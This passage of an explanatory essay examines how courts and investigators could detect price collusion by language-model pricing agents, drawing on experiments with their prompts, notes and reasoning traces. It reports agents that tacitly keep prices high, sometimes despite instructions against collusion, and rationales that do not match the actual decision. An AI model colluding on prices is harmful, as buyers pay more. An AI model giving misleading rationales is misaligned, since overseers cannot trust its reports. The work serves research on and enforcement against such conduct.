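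Hovenkamp believes the ban on coercion would have changed the result in the Las Vegas case, but this is doubtful because those hotels could refuse a recommendation and the statute doesn't define coercion. Scoring overrides, as in Atlantic City, comes closer to coercion. Two competitors that each ran the same language model on public prices might well meet the definition of using a common pricing algorithm, but neither would be liable without a conspiracy or coercion.

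### What each plus factor becomes

In all these cases, people chose a supplier and sent it data. But competing firms that use AI agents can each rent the same general-purpose language model, give it only public prices, and have no dealings with each other. The table shows how the main plus factors apply when an agent makes the decisions.

| Plus factor | When people set prices | When an agent sets prices | What the agent's text can add | Force as evidence of agreement |
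|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Calls, meetings, emails | Messages to a rival's agent | The exact words | Unchanged |
| Information exchange | Giving a rival confidential prices | Sending private data to a tool that rivals also use | Which data reached the agent, and when | Unchanged |
| Conduct against self-interest | Refusing to undercut despite spare capacity | Leaving a profitable price cut untried | Whether the agent considered a cut, and its reason for rejecting one | Weaker |
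| Motive | Falling profits in a market with few sellers | An instruction to maximise profit | The goal, word for word | Very weak |
| Monitoring and punishment | Auditing rivals' sales, starting a price war | Reading rivals' prices every round and responding at once | A planned response to a cut that never happened | Weaker |
| Pretext | Blaming costs for a planned increase | A rationale for the user that contradicts the trace | Both versions, for comparison | Weaker |
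| Destruction of records | Shredded files | Deleted notes, disabled logging | Gaps in the log and the settings behind them | Strong only if a person chose to delete |

Parallel conduct, the starting point of every case, is also weaker evidence of collusion when sellers use the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sellers raise their prices within the same week in 60 percent of cartels and 10 percent of innocent groups. The likelihood ratio is 6, so observing such an increase raises the probability of a cartel from an initial 10 percent to 40 percent. Now suppose that all the sellers use the same model, which tends to respond to the same public news in the same way, so that half of the innocent groups raise prices together. The ratio drops to 1.2, and the probability of a cartel rises from 10 percent to only about 12 percent. A provider's update to the model could even cause several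 firms to change their pricing policy abruptly on the same day, which would ordinarily look suspicious.

Conduct against self-interest is a plus factor because managers usually know what is good for their firm. An agent that never undercuts its rival, however, may simply not have discovered that a lower price would be more profitable. Ignorance is no longer a good explanation if the agent's reasoning trace shows that it worked out that a cut would be profitable and rejected it because the rival would respond. Even then, the trace describes tacit collusion. It would point to an agreement only if the agent gave a promise or an understanding with the rival as its reason.

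Motive was already a weak plus factor before software set prices. Almost every firm that uses a pricing agent will have told it to make money, so finding that instruction in a prompt hardly changes the odds of collusion.

Software has made monitoring easier. A human cartel might need an accountant to collect each member's sales figures, but a program can check every posted price all day, and a competitive seller has good reason to run one. Kovacic and colleagues already ranked enforcement as poor evidence of an agreement. An agent's plan to punish price cuts bears more on the economic test for collusion.

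A false explanation counts against a firm because the person who gave it probably knew the real reason and wanted to hide it. But a language model can produce a rationale unconnected with its decision even when nobody has anything to hide. Mismatches between an agent's reasoning trace and its stated rationale will therefore also occur at innocent firms, and their value as evidence depends on how often they do. If a manager edited the rationale before sending it to a customer, a false explanation counts against the firm as much as one a person wrote.

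Information exchange is still a plus factor, but the information may pass through the software instead of directly between competitors. Glad pointed out that most AI providers' published terms let them train on users' inputs by default. If competitors know this and put confidential prices into the same model, he suggested, the model could become the hub of a conspiracy. But contracts for business customers often rule out such training, so an investigator would have to check which terms applied. Conversations with the supplier can also be evidence, and Steptoe advises firms to consider whether they discussed which of their competitors use the tool.

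The terms of the Willow Bridge settlement were written for rent software and fit language models poorly. They bar the company from using any outside pricing product that contains an algorithm trained on anyone else's data. The department presumably meant rental data, but a literal reading would exclude every product that uses a general-purpose language model to set rents, because such models are trained on large amounts of other people's text.

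### Harrington's proposal to ban pricing rules

If separate agents can keep prices high without an agreement, looking harder for one won't help. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) proposed prohibiting the pricing rule itself. Harrington defines collusion as a reward-punishment scheme. Courts have to pursue the communication that leads to such a scheme because they can't inspect what is in a manager's head. They can in principle inspect a pricing program's strategy, so they could ban certain strategies without asking whether anyone agreed to them.

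Harrington's example has two firms that can each charge a low or a high price. Both earn 2 if both charge the low price and 4 if both charge the high one. If their prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 6 and the other earns 1. One rule is to charge the high price only if both firms charged it last time. Against a rival that follows this rule, undercutting gains a firm 2 once and loses it 2 in every later round. A firm will therefore keep its price high as long as it gives next round's profit more than half the weight of this round's. In this market, Harrington would prohibit any rule that makes a firm's price depend on its rival's previous price, but charging the high price would remain legal.

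A ban in a real market would have to be narrower, because competitive sellers also react to their rivals. Harrington suggested judging each candidate by a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(program falls under the ban, given that it is collusive) ÷ P(program falls under the ban, given that it is competitive)

To find rules with a high ratio, researchers would let learning programs compete in simulated markets and look for features that appear when prices end up high but not when they are competitive. They would then forbid those features, run the simulations again and see whether prices fell. Harrington was hopeful that this could work, because a firm can estimate demand or adjust quickly to changes in stock without influencing what its rivals charge later. Such a ban would not fit Section 1 of the Sherman Act, but Harrington thought the Federal Trade Commission might enforce it under its separate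 power to stop unfair methods of competition.

An investigator could check a pricing program by reading its code or by feeding it inputs and recording the prices it sets. Reading works for the Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiments. Each program stores a value for every price in every situation, so listing the highest-valued price in each situation reveals its whole pricing rule. Harrington doubted that reading code would work for deep learning, which language models use, and expected to rely on test inputs there. A tester would change only the rival's price, keep costs and demand fixed, and see how the program responded.

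Nobody can read a pricing rule from the billions of numbers inside a language model. The model's written reasoning does not fully provide the view into the price-setter's head that Harrington wanted, because it concerns only one decision and a pricing rule also covers what the agent would do in situations that have not arisen. The reasoning may not even accurately describe how the agent made that one decision.

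Test inputs suit language models better, with some complications. An agent's price depends on everything in its prompt, including the wording. The DeepSeek model, for instance, charged far more when researchers recast the pricing game as a mathematics problem. A tester therefore has to restore the exact instructions, notes and market data, and repeat each test because the model can give different answers to the same input. Harrington worried that a program might have changed since the period under suspicion. An agent changes whenever it rewrites its notes or its provider replaces the model. If someone has saved the original model and its inputs, though, an investigator can rerun the same decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human manager.

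### Whose intention the text expresses

Plans that an agent wrote are harder to attribute to the firm than instructions that a manager typed, which are the firm's own words. For example, an agent may write in its notes that it will hold its price because the rival always follows, and no one at the firm may read this.

Harrington argued that the firm would not be liable under Section 1 because its managers chose the program independently and did not foresee that it would collude. A company is liable for its employees' antitrust violations even when they disobeyed its orders, but someone must still have had the required state of mind. To consider whether a program could have one, Harrington used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and answers questions correctly without understanding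 them. A program that worked this way could not share an understanding with a competitor's program. Even a program that understood its own actions would also have to understand that the other program understood them, and Harrington doubted that a court would ever find this.

Part of that argument is out of date, because agents built on language models do write about what a rival expects and how it will react, whether or not they understand what they write. Harrington also discusses lawyers who take the opposite view, that software is always the product of its programmers, who can program it to obey the Sherman Act. He answers that the programs would only have to avoid the kinds of communication forbidden to managers, and could still lawfully coordinate through prices alone, as people can.

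US officials now look for intent in the people who use the software. Glad says intent depends on what someone knew when they contributed to the system and relied on it, and on what they did with that knowledge. Prosecutors would have to show that the person acted intentionally, but not that they knew the conduct was a crime. Hovenkamp likewise thinks that liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do. Under this approach, the agent's note about its rival does not count as the firm's intention, and whether it might be the model's intention is legally irrelevant.

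The agent's note can still become evidence about a person who reads it. A pricing manager who reads that the agent has accepted a rival's offer to raise prices together, and leaves the agent running, has gone along with a deal. If the note shows only that the agent expects the rival to follow, the manager has learned of tacit collusion, which is lawful.

This approach is least satisfactory when two firms' agents exchange messages and settle on a price though nobody asked them to. Glad mentioned agents that coordinate with other conspirators' agents, but in his example a human conspirator had deployed them to do so. A court that wanted to hold the firms liable could extend the rule on employees, since each firm gave its agent authority over prices and a way to reach a competitor. The objection is that an agent is not an employee and that no one at either firm formed an agreement. The case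 for extending the rule seems stronger, because otherwise a firm could escape liability by making sure nobody read the messages.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* goes much further, proposing that the law treat the use of such an agent as implying an intention to collude and require the firm to show from the agent's behaviour that the agent does not undermine competition.

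### Whether the line between competition and collusion survives

The same paper argues that reasoning agents could erase the legal distinction between competition and collusion while the harm to customers stays the same. In its experiments, agents tacitly colluded even when instructed not to, so an innocent prompt does not guarantee competitive prices. The agents' reasoning traces didn't reveal the collusion either, and the paper concludes that only certification based on behaviour is adequate.

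Others think existing law can adapt. Courts have accepted new kinds of economic evidence before, and experts could analyse agents' prices with the statistical screens they already use to look for cartels. The paper argues, however, that prices can be high and market shares stable without collusion, so screens alone cannot establish who is responsible.

For shared software, the hotel and rent cases support the second view, because judges could treat data that passed through a supplier as a form of information exchange without needing a new category. Glad expects software to leave more evidence than a cartel run on paper. Every query to a language model is logged, and every change of settings is timestamped. Engineers, data scientists and account managers may all know how the system works, and the department now pays whistleblowers. It paid the first reward, $1 million, in January 2026.

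But all of that evidence concerns something the firms did together. When two agents work separately, using public prices, a complete set of logs would show that nobody agreed to anything. The investigator would have plenty of evidence but no offence to charge, so the gap the position paper identifies is more in the law than in the evidence. Page's suggestion that courts should target identifiable communications would not close that gap, but Harrington's proposed ban on pricing rules might.

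The paper's worry about evidence is better founded when a cartel exists. If separate agents can produce high, stable and parallel prices, firms that did make a deal can blame their agents, and several of the usual plus factors no longer disprove that explanation. Glad warned companies that "the model did it" would only lead investigators to their next question. To convict, prosecutors would have to answer that question beyond reasonable doubt, and they have little experience with such cases. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that no court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. A 2015 prosecution ended in a plea deal, and the Justice Department considered criminal charges over rent software before choosing a civil case.

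### Keeping prompts and logs

An investigator can use an agent's text only if somebody has kept it. US civil procedure requires parties who expect a lawsuit to preserve relevant electronic records. If a party destroys such records to deprive the other side of them, the judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. This duty is not limited to email, so it should cover saved prompts, notes and traces, but it does not require a firm to record traces in the first place. Missing traces are weak evidence of concealment if the system discards its working text after every decision, but switching off the logs after a subpoena arrives would be strong evidence.

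Official documents on pricing software cover code and data more than reasoning. Willow Bridge must give the government documents describing how its software is trained and determines prices, report changes to either process, and allow inspection of the code and a plain-language version of it. For an agent built on a language model, the code might do little more than send a prompt to a provider and collect the answer, so equivalent access would have to include the prompt, the agent's notes and the model version. California's statute has no record-keeping rule. Glad spoke of query logs as evidence but did not discuss reasoning traces.

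The Justice Department's guidance on corporate compliance, updated in November 2024, includes questions about whether a firm assesses the antitrust risks of its AI and pricing tools and involves compliance staff when it introduces them. Glad advised firms to find out what data goes into each tool and where the results go. A firm that uses a closed model may know both and still not have the full trace, so an investigator would also have to request it from the provider before any scheduled deletion.

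## What an agent's instructions show

An agent's instructions are more like the documents courts already use as evidence than any other text around the agent, because someone at the firm usually wrote or chose them. They record what the firm asked for, but experiments show that this request is a poor guide to the prices that follow.

### Two ordinary instructions

Fish and colleagues gave their pricing agents one of two texts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies, and neither mentioned collusion. The first text, the profit version, repeated the goal and added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting version, allowed "possibly risky or aggressive" experiments and included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

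The researchers ran 21 markets with each version, giving both sellers the same text, and compared the last 50 of the 300 rounds. The GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price of 1.47 with both versions. Under the undercutting version, they charged 1.69 on average and earned 28.6 per round, which is a Δ of about 0.55. Under the profit version, they charged substantially more, in some runs more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits came close to the monopoly level. If the wording had no effect, a price difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times, and a profit difference this large less than once in 20.

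The undercutting version differed from the other in emphasis and did not give the agents a fact they lacked. When the researchers asked new agents whether a lower price than the competitor's typically leads to more sales, agents with either text answered yes in 20 of 20 trials.

The wording of instructions also affected profits in auctions where two agents bid repeatedly for an item they valued equally. One version stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other stressed that higher bids win more often. Agents given the first version made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 percent for agents given the second.

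Some changes to the instructions that should have affected prices had little effect. Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting version to say that profit received sooner was "always preferred" to profit received later. In theory this should lower prices, because a seller who cares less about the future has less to fear from a price war. The average price was 1.689 before the change and 1.685 after it.

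Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found a large effect when they expressed the same idea as a number. They told each agent, built on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, how much weight to give future profit. Two agents with a weight of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, two with a weight of 0 at the competitive price of 1.47, and one of each at about 1.62. The two studies need not conflict, since a preference for early profit can be very slight. An investigator should therefore look for a planning horizon in the prompt, but not take a vague preference for quick profits as a sign that prices were competitive.

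The effect of instructions also depends on the model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a newer model, using only the profit version. The agents still set high prices, averaging 1.79 with a Δ of about 0.43, but the experiment didn't test whether the undercutting version would have led to lower ones.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both texts on another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 markets each. The profit version again led to higher prices and profits. The undercutting version, which had produced prices above the competitive level with GPT-4, led to an average price below that level. Only 29 percent of its runs ended above the competitive level, compared with 76 percent under the profit version. An investigator who wants to know what a prompt does therefore has to test it on the model the firm used.

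### What an innocent-looking prompt proves

A prompt that doesn't mention collusion doesn't guarantee competitive prices, and it is only weak evidence that the firm had no agreement with its rivals. Almost every innocent firm would have such a prompt, but so would most members of a cartel, because managers who fix prices over the phone don't need to mention it in a prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98 percent of innocent firms and 80 percent of cartel members have one. The likelihood ratio is about 0.8, and finding such a prompt lowers the probability of a cartel from 25 percent to 21 percent.

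The profit version is not a sign of guilt either, since any manager might write it. A firm could also choose those words because it had found that they lead to high prices, but the text would not show this. Earlier drafts, test results and emails about why the firm preferred one wording would be much more informative. A firm that tried both versions alone and kept the more profitable one would still not have agreed to anything, but the records would point to an agreement if they showed that competitors had discussed which wording to use.

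A further experiment suggests how the choice of prompt might become a plus factor. Fish and colleagues put a seller with the profit version against one with the undercutting version. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the profit version charged more than its rival and earned less. It also charged less than sellers did when both had the profit version.

An investigator could run the same comparison with two firms' real prompts. If one firm would have earned more by switching to a more aggressive prompt while its rival's stayed the same, keeping the old prompt was against its interest. That would count as a plus factor only if there were evidence that the firm had tested the alternatives, and many firms will never have done so.

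### Instructions not to collude

A cautious firm might add a line forbidding collusion. Two research teams have tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

In the position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the researchers told agents to maximise profit but added that it was imperative to avoid "both intentional and tacit collusion". They used the same small DeepSeek model (7 billion parameters) as in their other experiments and ran 20 markets for each instruction. With the warning against collusion, the model's average price rose from 1.669 to 1.900. When they also included Wikipedia's description of how a cartel works, the price rose further, to 2.068.

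Keppo and colleagues told agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how. They ran five markets for each condition. The average price for two patient agents fell from 2.312 to 1.044, just above the unit cost of 1 and well below the competitive price.

The table shows these results alongside others from the position paper. Keppo and colleagues reported prices but not Δ, so the values marked with an asterisk were calculated from their average prices using the demand formula, assuming both sellers charged the average price.

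| Model | Instruction | Average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | Maximise profit | 1.669 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | Maximise profit, avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.188 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | Maximise profit, collude | 1.782 | 0.611 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit | 1.554 | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit, avoid collusion | 1.474 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5-mini | Maximise profit | 2.312 | 0.14* |
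| GPT-5-mini | Maximise profit, avoid collusion | 1.044 | −1.8* |

When the small DeepSeek model was told to avoid collusion, Δ fell by more than half, but buyers paid more. The model even charged more than it did when told to collude. Someone who saw only the Δ column would therefore wrongly think that the instruction had worked.

As in the symbolic mathematics test, Δ can fall because sellers charge too much. By the demand formula, two sellers who charge 2.35 earn the same as two who charge the competitive price, because so many buyers buy nothing. Δ is 0 in both cases, although buyers pay 60 percent more at the higher price. Similarly, a Δ of 0.188 could mean that both sellers charge about 1.53 or both charge about 2.30.

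The price alone is just as easy to misread. If both DeepSeek sellers had charged a steady 1.90, their Δ would have been almost 1. It was only 0.188, so 1.90 must be an average of prices that differed widely between sellers, rounds or runs. Some studies, including Garra, calculate Δ from prices instead of profits, which would give about 0.94 for the same result, close to perfect collusion. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini charged 2.312, which is 57 percent above the competitive level. If the sellers kept to that price, they earned only slightly more than they would have under competition, even though the price looks like extreme collusion.

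The studies probably conflict because they used different models. The 7B model was bad at following instructions of any kind. When the researchers told it to maximise demand, which calls for the lowest possible price, it charged 1.839 and sold fewer units than when it was maximising profit. Even with no competitor, it scored only 0.72 on a scale where 1 is the best possible profit. The position paper attributes the higher prices to less rational behaviour, and suggests that the extra text interfered with the model's performance. GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, charged almost exactly the competitive price when told to avoid collusion. The paper's claim that agents go on colluding despite such instructions therefore holds, at most, for the small model.

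Differences in design may also have contributed. The position paper's agents began with one round of prices within five cents of the competitive level. An agent that responded to the instruction by leaving its price alone would have looked perfectly competitive, so this starting point may partly explain the result for GPT-5.4. The paper also averaged prices over all 300 rounds, including any very high prices the agents tried early on, whereas Keppo and colleagues ended a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

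Even GPT-5-mini, which avoided collusion, charged well below the competitive price. At 1.044, each seller would earn about 2.2 per round, roughly a tenth of what it would earn at the competitive price. Two agents told to give no weight to the future, but told nothing about collusion, also charged about 1.05. The model may have been applying the textbook result that sellers of identical products compete until price equals cost, but that result doesn't hold in this market. When one of the two agents couldn't see its rival's past prices, the same instruction led to an average price of 1.444, close to the competitive level.

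A line in an agent's prompt forbidding collusion is mainly evidence of the firm's compliance policy. A cartel member could easily add one, and a law-abiding firm might never think of it, so its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. The line is more useful when investigators test its effect. Suppose a firm's prompt includes the line, and its model prices near cost in tests whenever the line is present. If the firm nevertheless earned large margins, the agent may have received a different prompt, or someone may have overridden its prices. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to include such an instruction and that authorities might be unable to verify it. Complete logs of what the firm sent to the model would make checking easier.

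Incriminating instructions also need to be tested for their effect on prices. The position paper's researchers told the 7B model outright to collude, but they also tried a softer prompt that recommended working with the competitor to raise prices and warned against starting a price war. With the softer prompt, the average price was 1.660, almost the same as with the plain instruction to maximise profit. A lawyer would still want that prompt as evidence of what the firm hoped for, but by itself it would not show that a competitor had agreed or that the instruction had raised prices.

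### Instructions written by a model

People wrote the instructions discussed so far, but developers increasingly let a language model revise an agent's prompt based on the agent's performance. It is therefore possible that no one at the firm chose the words. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) tested what happens when two competing sellers receive the revised prompt.

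Tian, a researcher at Sakana AI, used GPT-5.2 to run two sellers. Each sold one product and had the same basic instruction to maximise the user's profit and explore a wide range of prices. Each could see its own costs, sales and profits, and its rival's prices but nothing else about its rival. The sellers competed in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each and kept notes on their reasoning.

A language model then revised a page of strategic guidance, with the aim of maximising aggregate profit. It worked through eight records, one for each of the two competing sellers in each of the four markets, and revised the page after reading each one. The records included the sellers' notes. Both sellers then received the new guidance and played the four markets again. Tian repeated this cycle three times, starting with no guidance.

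Tian tried to prevent the guidance from becoming a secret channel between the sellers. The editor could use only ordinary keyboard characters, which ruled out hidden codes in unusual symbols. It also had to keep its advice general and leave out specific prices and profits. It could recommend gradual price changes, for example, but not name a price for both sellers to charge.

The sellers already charged more than the competitive price before they had any guidance, and total profit did not change significantly over the three revisions. However, the distance between each seller's profit and its profit under a joint monopoly was smaller after the third revision than at the start (p = 0.03). Tian interprets this as better coordination.

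Those two results are compatible because the distance is measured for each seller separately. Suppose each would earn 30 under a monopoly. If one earns 40 and the other 10, their distances from that level are 10 and 20, or 30 in total. If both earn 25, the total distance is only 10, although their combined profit is still 50. The sellers share the profits more evenly in the second case but take no more from buyers. Cartels often try to divide their gains in a stable way, but two copies of the same model with the same guidance might well end up with similar profits anyway.

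The evidence is also thin. Tian ran one sequence of three revisions on four markets and could have compared any of the three with the starting point, so a single p-value of 0.03 is not strong evidence. Stable pricing carried over to four new markets, which suggests that the guidance was not just fitted to the original ones, but the new markets were similar to the first four. The experiment also had no comparison group in which each seller's guidance came only from its own records.

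### Reading the rewritten guidance

Tian also published the guidance from each revision and argues that it increasingly contains mechanisms for tacit coordination. Most of the passages Tian relies on could also describe competitive behavior.

The second version includes the advice that when competitors' prices drift upwards, the best response is often to "ratchet" upwards too, keeping a stable discount or premium relative to them. Tian reads this as a way for prices to move in parallel. If both sellers follow the advice, each increase could prompt another, and neither would have a reason to bring prices back down. But a competitive seller also raises its price when its rival becomes more expensive, because it can then charge more without losing as many customers.

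The size of the response helps to distinguish the two. In the standard pricing game, if a rival raises its price from 1.47 to 1.80, the other seller would maximise its immediate profit by charging about 1.61, which is less than half of the rival's increase. Keeping the same relative position would mean matching the full increase. A seller that repeatedly does so gives up immediate profit. It may expect the rival to keep prices high in return, or it may be using a crude rule of thumb.

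Stable relative discounts are similarly ambiguous. A supermarket that always prices its own brand 10% below the leading one is following a common, lawful strategy, but in a cartel, a fixed gap could preserve an agreed division of the market. An investigator would want to know whether the cheaper seller kept the gap even when a larger discount would have been more profitable.

Tian suggests that advice to avoid ties reduces conflict between the sellers. But the simplest way to avoid matching a rival's price is to undercut it. The third version says that profit often comes from being "a clear value option", priced below the main group of competitors, and advises against being the most expensive. With only two sellers, the main group is the other seller, so if both followed this advice literally, they would undercut each other. On its wording alone, this part of the guidance fits competition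 better than collusion.

Some of the advice is also wrong about how the market works. The guidance contains warnings about sudden "cliffs" in demand and special effects when prices tie. Tian's demand formula is smooth, so a small change in price always produces a small change in sales, and nothing special happens at a tie. The editor may have misread gradual changes in buyers' price sensitivity, which Tian had built into the markets. Tian argues that looking for the same cliffs gives both sellers common knowledge of the market's boundaries. Two sellers could coordinate around an imaginary boundary, but an investigator should not treat the guidance as a reliable account of how the market worked.

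Several experiments could show which reading is right. The most direct would be to force one seller to cut its price for a round, as Calvano's team did with simpler algorithms. If the other seller punished the cut and prices then recovered, that would support the collusive reading. Researchers could also give the guidance to only one seller. Advice that raises a seller's profit whatever its rival does is ordinary business advice, but if it does so only when the rival has it too, it looks much more like a means of coordination. A third experiment would be to delete the passage about ratcheting, rerun the same markets and see whether prices fell. If they didn't, the suspicious-sounding passage would have had little effect on them.

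### The shared prompt as a link

In Tian's experiment, both competitors received the same guidance from the same editor, a simple fact that disputes over the word "ratchet" can obscure. The editor had read each seller's costs, sales and notes, which the other seller could not see. The ban on numbers and unusual characters kept codes and exact prices out of the guidance, but the guidance could still include lessons drawn from a rival's private records or give both sellers a common plan.

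Tian describes the result as tacit collusion because the agents exchanged no messages. That description might not hold if real firms knowingly used such a system. A supplier that used all its customers' private logs to improve one pricing prompt, then sent the new version to each of them, would be pooling data much as the software in the Atlantic City hotel case allegedly did. An investigator would then have evidence of information exchange, a familiar plus factor, regardless of the prompt's wording. The important evidence would be the supplier's contracts, what each customer knew about the others, and a revision history showing whose data went into each version.

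Identical prompts are weaker evidence of collusion when they come from a public source. Fish and colleagues mention OpenAI's GPT Store, announced in January 2024, where people share customised versions of ChatGPT, including several that help with pricing. Two sellers could choose the same one without any contact. They also quote a warning from the law firm Winston & Strawn against adopting pricing software on the understanding that others in the industry use it and that it will help to stabilise prices. The legal risk comes from that understanding, which the prompt will rarely record.

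Matching text in two competitors' prompts is weaker evidence of contact between them when many unrelated firms use the same text. A sentence from a popular template is almost no evidence of contact, but a long passage found only in their two prompts is hard to explain without a common source, especially if both copies contain the same mistake about how demand works. That source could still be a consultant or supplier whom each firm hired separately, so the next step is to find out who wrote the passage and whether either firm knew the other had it.

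Most of the experiments described here gave both sellers the same instructions, so the sellers were already linked in this way. In the test that gave each seller a different version, both still charged more than the competitive price, so high prices don't require a shared prompt. A shared prompt may still raise prices further, since sellers with the profit version charged more against each other than against a rival with the undercutting version. An investigator can test this in a real case by changing the prompt of one firm's agent, leaving the rest of the market as it was, and measuring how far both prices fall.

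## What an agent's notes and messages show

An agent's notes and messages are its own writing, unlike its instructions. Messages to a competitor's agent are the nearest equivalent of the phone calls and letters that have exposed human cartels.

### Price wars in the notes

Fish and colleagues saved all of the roughly 25,200 plans that their GPT-4 agents wrote in 42 two-seller markets. Half of the markets used the profit version of the instructions, which led to higher prices, and half used the undercutting version. The researchers split the plans into 88,419 sentences and searched them for the phrases "price war" and "pricing war". Only 239 sentences contained either phrase, so fewer than one plan in a hundred mentioned a price war.

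A sentence about a price war could be a plan to start one, so the researchers checked the 239 sentences with an embedding model, which converts each sentence into a list of numbers (3,072 here) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the sentences with two reference points, one built from phrases like "Avoid a price war" and the other from phrases like "Start a price war". Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the first. A typical plan was to "avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the profit version.

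Keppo and colleagues found similar text from a different model. Two patient DeepSeek agents stressed the need to avoid destructive price wars when giving reasons for their high prices. Keppo and colleagues treat these reasons as suggestive, not as an explanation of how the model arrived at its prices.

None of these agents had an agreement with its rival, yet they wrote about avoiding price wars. An investigator who finds such a note at a real firm has therefore learned little about whether the firm made a deal. The note is more relevant to the economic test for collusion, because it suggests that the agent expects its rival to respond to a price cut.

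The number of such notes is also a poor guide to prices. When Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting version to favour early profit over later profit, average prices stayed almost the same. But the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, and 91 of the 94 sentences mentioning them were closer to avoiding one. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the model to write more about it.

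A search for two phrases misses most of what agents write, so Fish and colleagues also grouped all 88,419 sentences by meaning. They shortened the list of 3,072 numbers representing each sentence to 20, then used a standard algorithm to divide the sentences into 20 groups. Each group held between 2.5 and 9.1 percent of the sentences. GPT-4o then summarised each group in four words, based on its ten most typical sentences.

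Agents with the undercutting version generally wrote more about exploring and undercutting, while agents with the profit version wrote more about holding prices steady and reacting to the competitor. The group of sentences most typical of the undercutting version was "Continue undercutting competitor's price", and the one most typical of the profit version was about keeping prices within the same profitable range. Another group was about reducing production costs, which the agents had no power to do, so a plan in an agent's notes may have no effect on its prices.

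These patterns show that the instructions affected both the notes and the prices, but not that the notes affected the prices, since the instructions could have produced each separately. Research on people has the same problem. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which managers with lower cognitive skills favoured undercutting in a survey and also set lower prices in practice. Cognitive ability might have influenced the prices directly, and researchers can't rerun the same day with only a manager's opinion changed.

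### Replacing the notes

With software, a researcher can do that. Fish and colleagues call their method implantation. They restored one agent's situation from a finished run, just before a chosen round, with the same instructions, rival and record of prices and profits. They replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence that an agent had written elsewhere in the experiment, and erased its other notes file, called insights, in case it contradicted the new plan. Then they asked the model for a price and compared it with the price from the original run.

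They did this with three sentences about avoiding price wars, for both sellers in all 42 markets and for each round from 2 to 13, for a total of 3,024 reruns. They then did the same with four sentences about undercutting, for 4,032 reruns. The table gives the average change in price on the usual scale, where each unit costs 1 to make.

| Implanted plan | Reruns | All markets | Profit version | Undercutting version |
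|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid price wars | 3,024 | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the rival | 4,032 | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Prices moved in the direction a human reader would expect from each plan. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the instructions and market history stayed the same, so neither can explain the change.

The effect also depended on which instructions the agent had. Agents with the profit version raised their prices less after a plan to avoid price wars, and cut them more after a plan to undercut. Fish and colleagues infer that the profit version already inclined agents to avoid price wars, even though their plans seldom mentioned price wars. If so, an investigator who searched the notes for "price war" would miss most of this tendency, but could detect it by swapping the notes and rerunning the decision.

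The effects are small. A change of 0.039 is between 4 and 5 percent of a monopolist's markup, which would be about 0.92, and less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The researchers measured only the next price, early in the game, so the effect might have grown or faded if the agent had kept the new plan for many rounds. Neither result is likely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but the test treats the reruns as independent even though they all come from the same 42 markets.

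Erasing the insights file complicates the comparison because two things changed at once. It can't explain why the two kinds of plan had opposite effects, since the researchers erased the file in both cases. The 0.077 difference between them must come from the plans. Erasing the file could still account for part of either shift, and another set of reruns with a neutral sentence would have shown how much. In a separate test with a single seller, the agent still found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when the researchers erased only the insights.

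The experiment also used an early version of GPT-4. Fish and colleagues returned to the pricing game with GPT-5.2 in 2026 but reported only prices and profits, so their work doesn't show whether a newer model follows its notes as closely.

Finally, implantation shows that an agent acts on a plan it reads, but not that the agent's original plan caused its original price. An agent might write a plan to avoid price wars and then choose its price by copying the previous price. To test a real firm's agent, an investigator would have to remove or alter the notes the agent actually had. The reasoning a model writes immediately before it names a price needs separate tests, such as the causal graphs Lee and Park used.

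### Whether the prices match the notes

If agents avoid price cuts because they expect retaliation, it helps to know whether they retaliate themselves. Fish and colleagues looked for this in the prices from rounds 101 to 300, using a simple regression:

price now = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price + error

A positive δ means that an agent tends to follow its rival's price cuts and increases. A positive γ means that the agent's own price is sticky, so any response lasts for several rounds.

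| | Own last price (γ) | Rival's last price (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit version | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| Undercutting version | 0.280 | 0.022 |

Under the profit version, if a rival cut its price by 10 cents for one round, the agent would cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round and by half a cent in the round after that. Under the undercutting version, the response was about a fifth as large and only marginally significant. The agents that wrote more about price wars also reacted more strongly to their rivals. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme.

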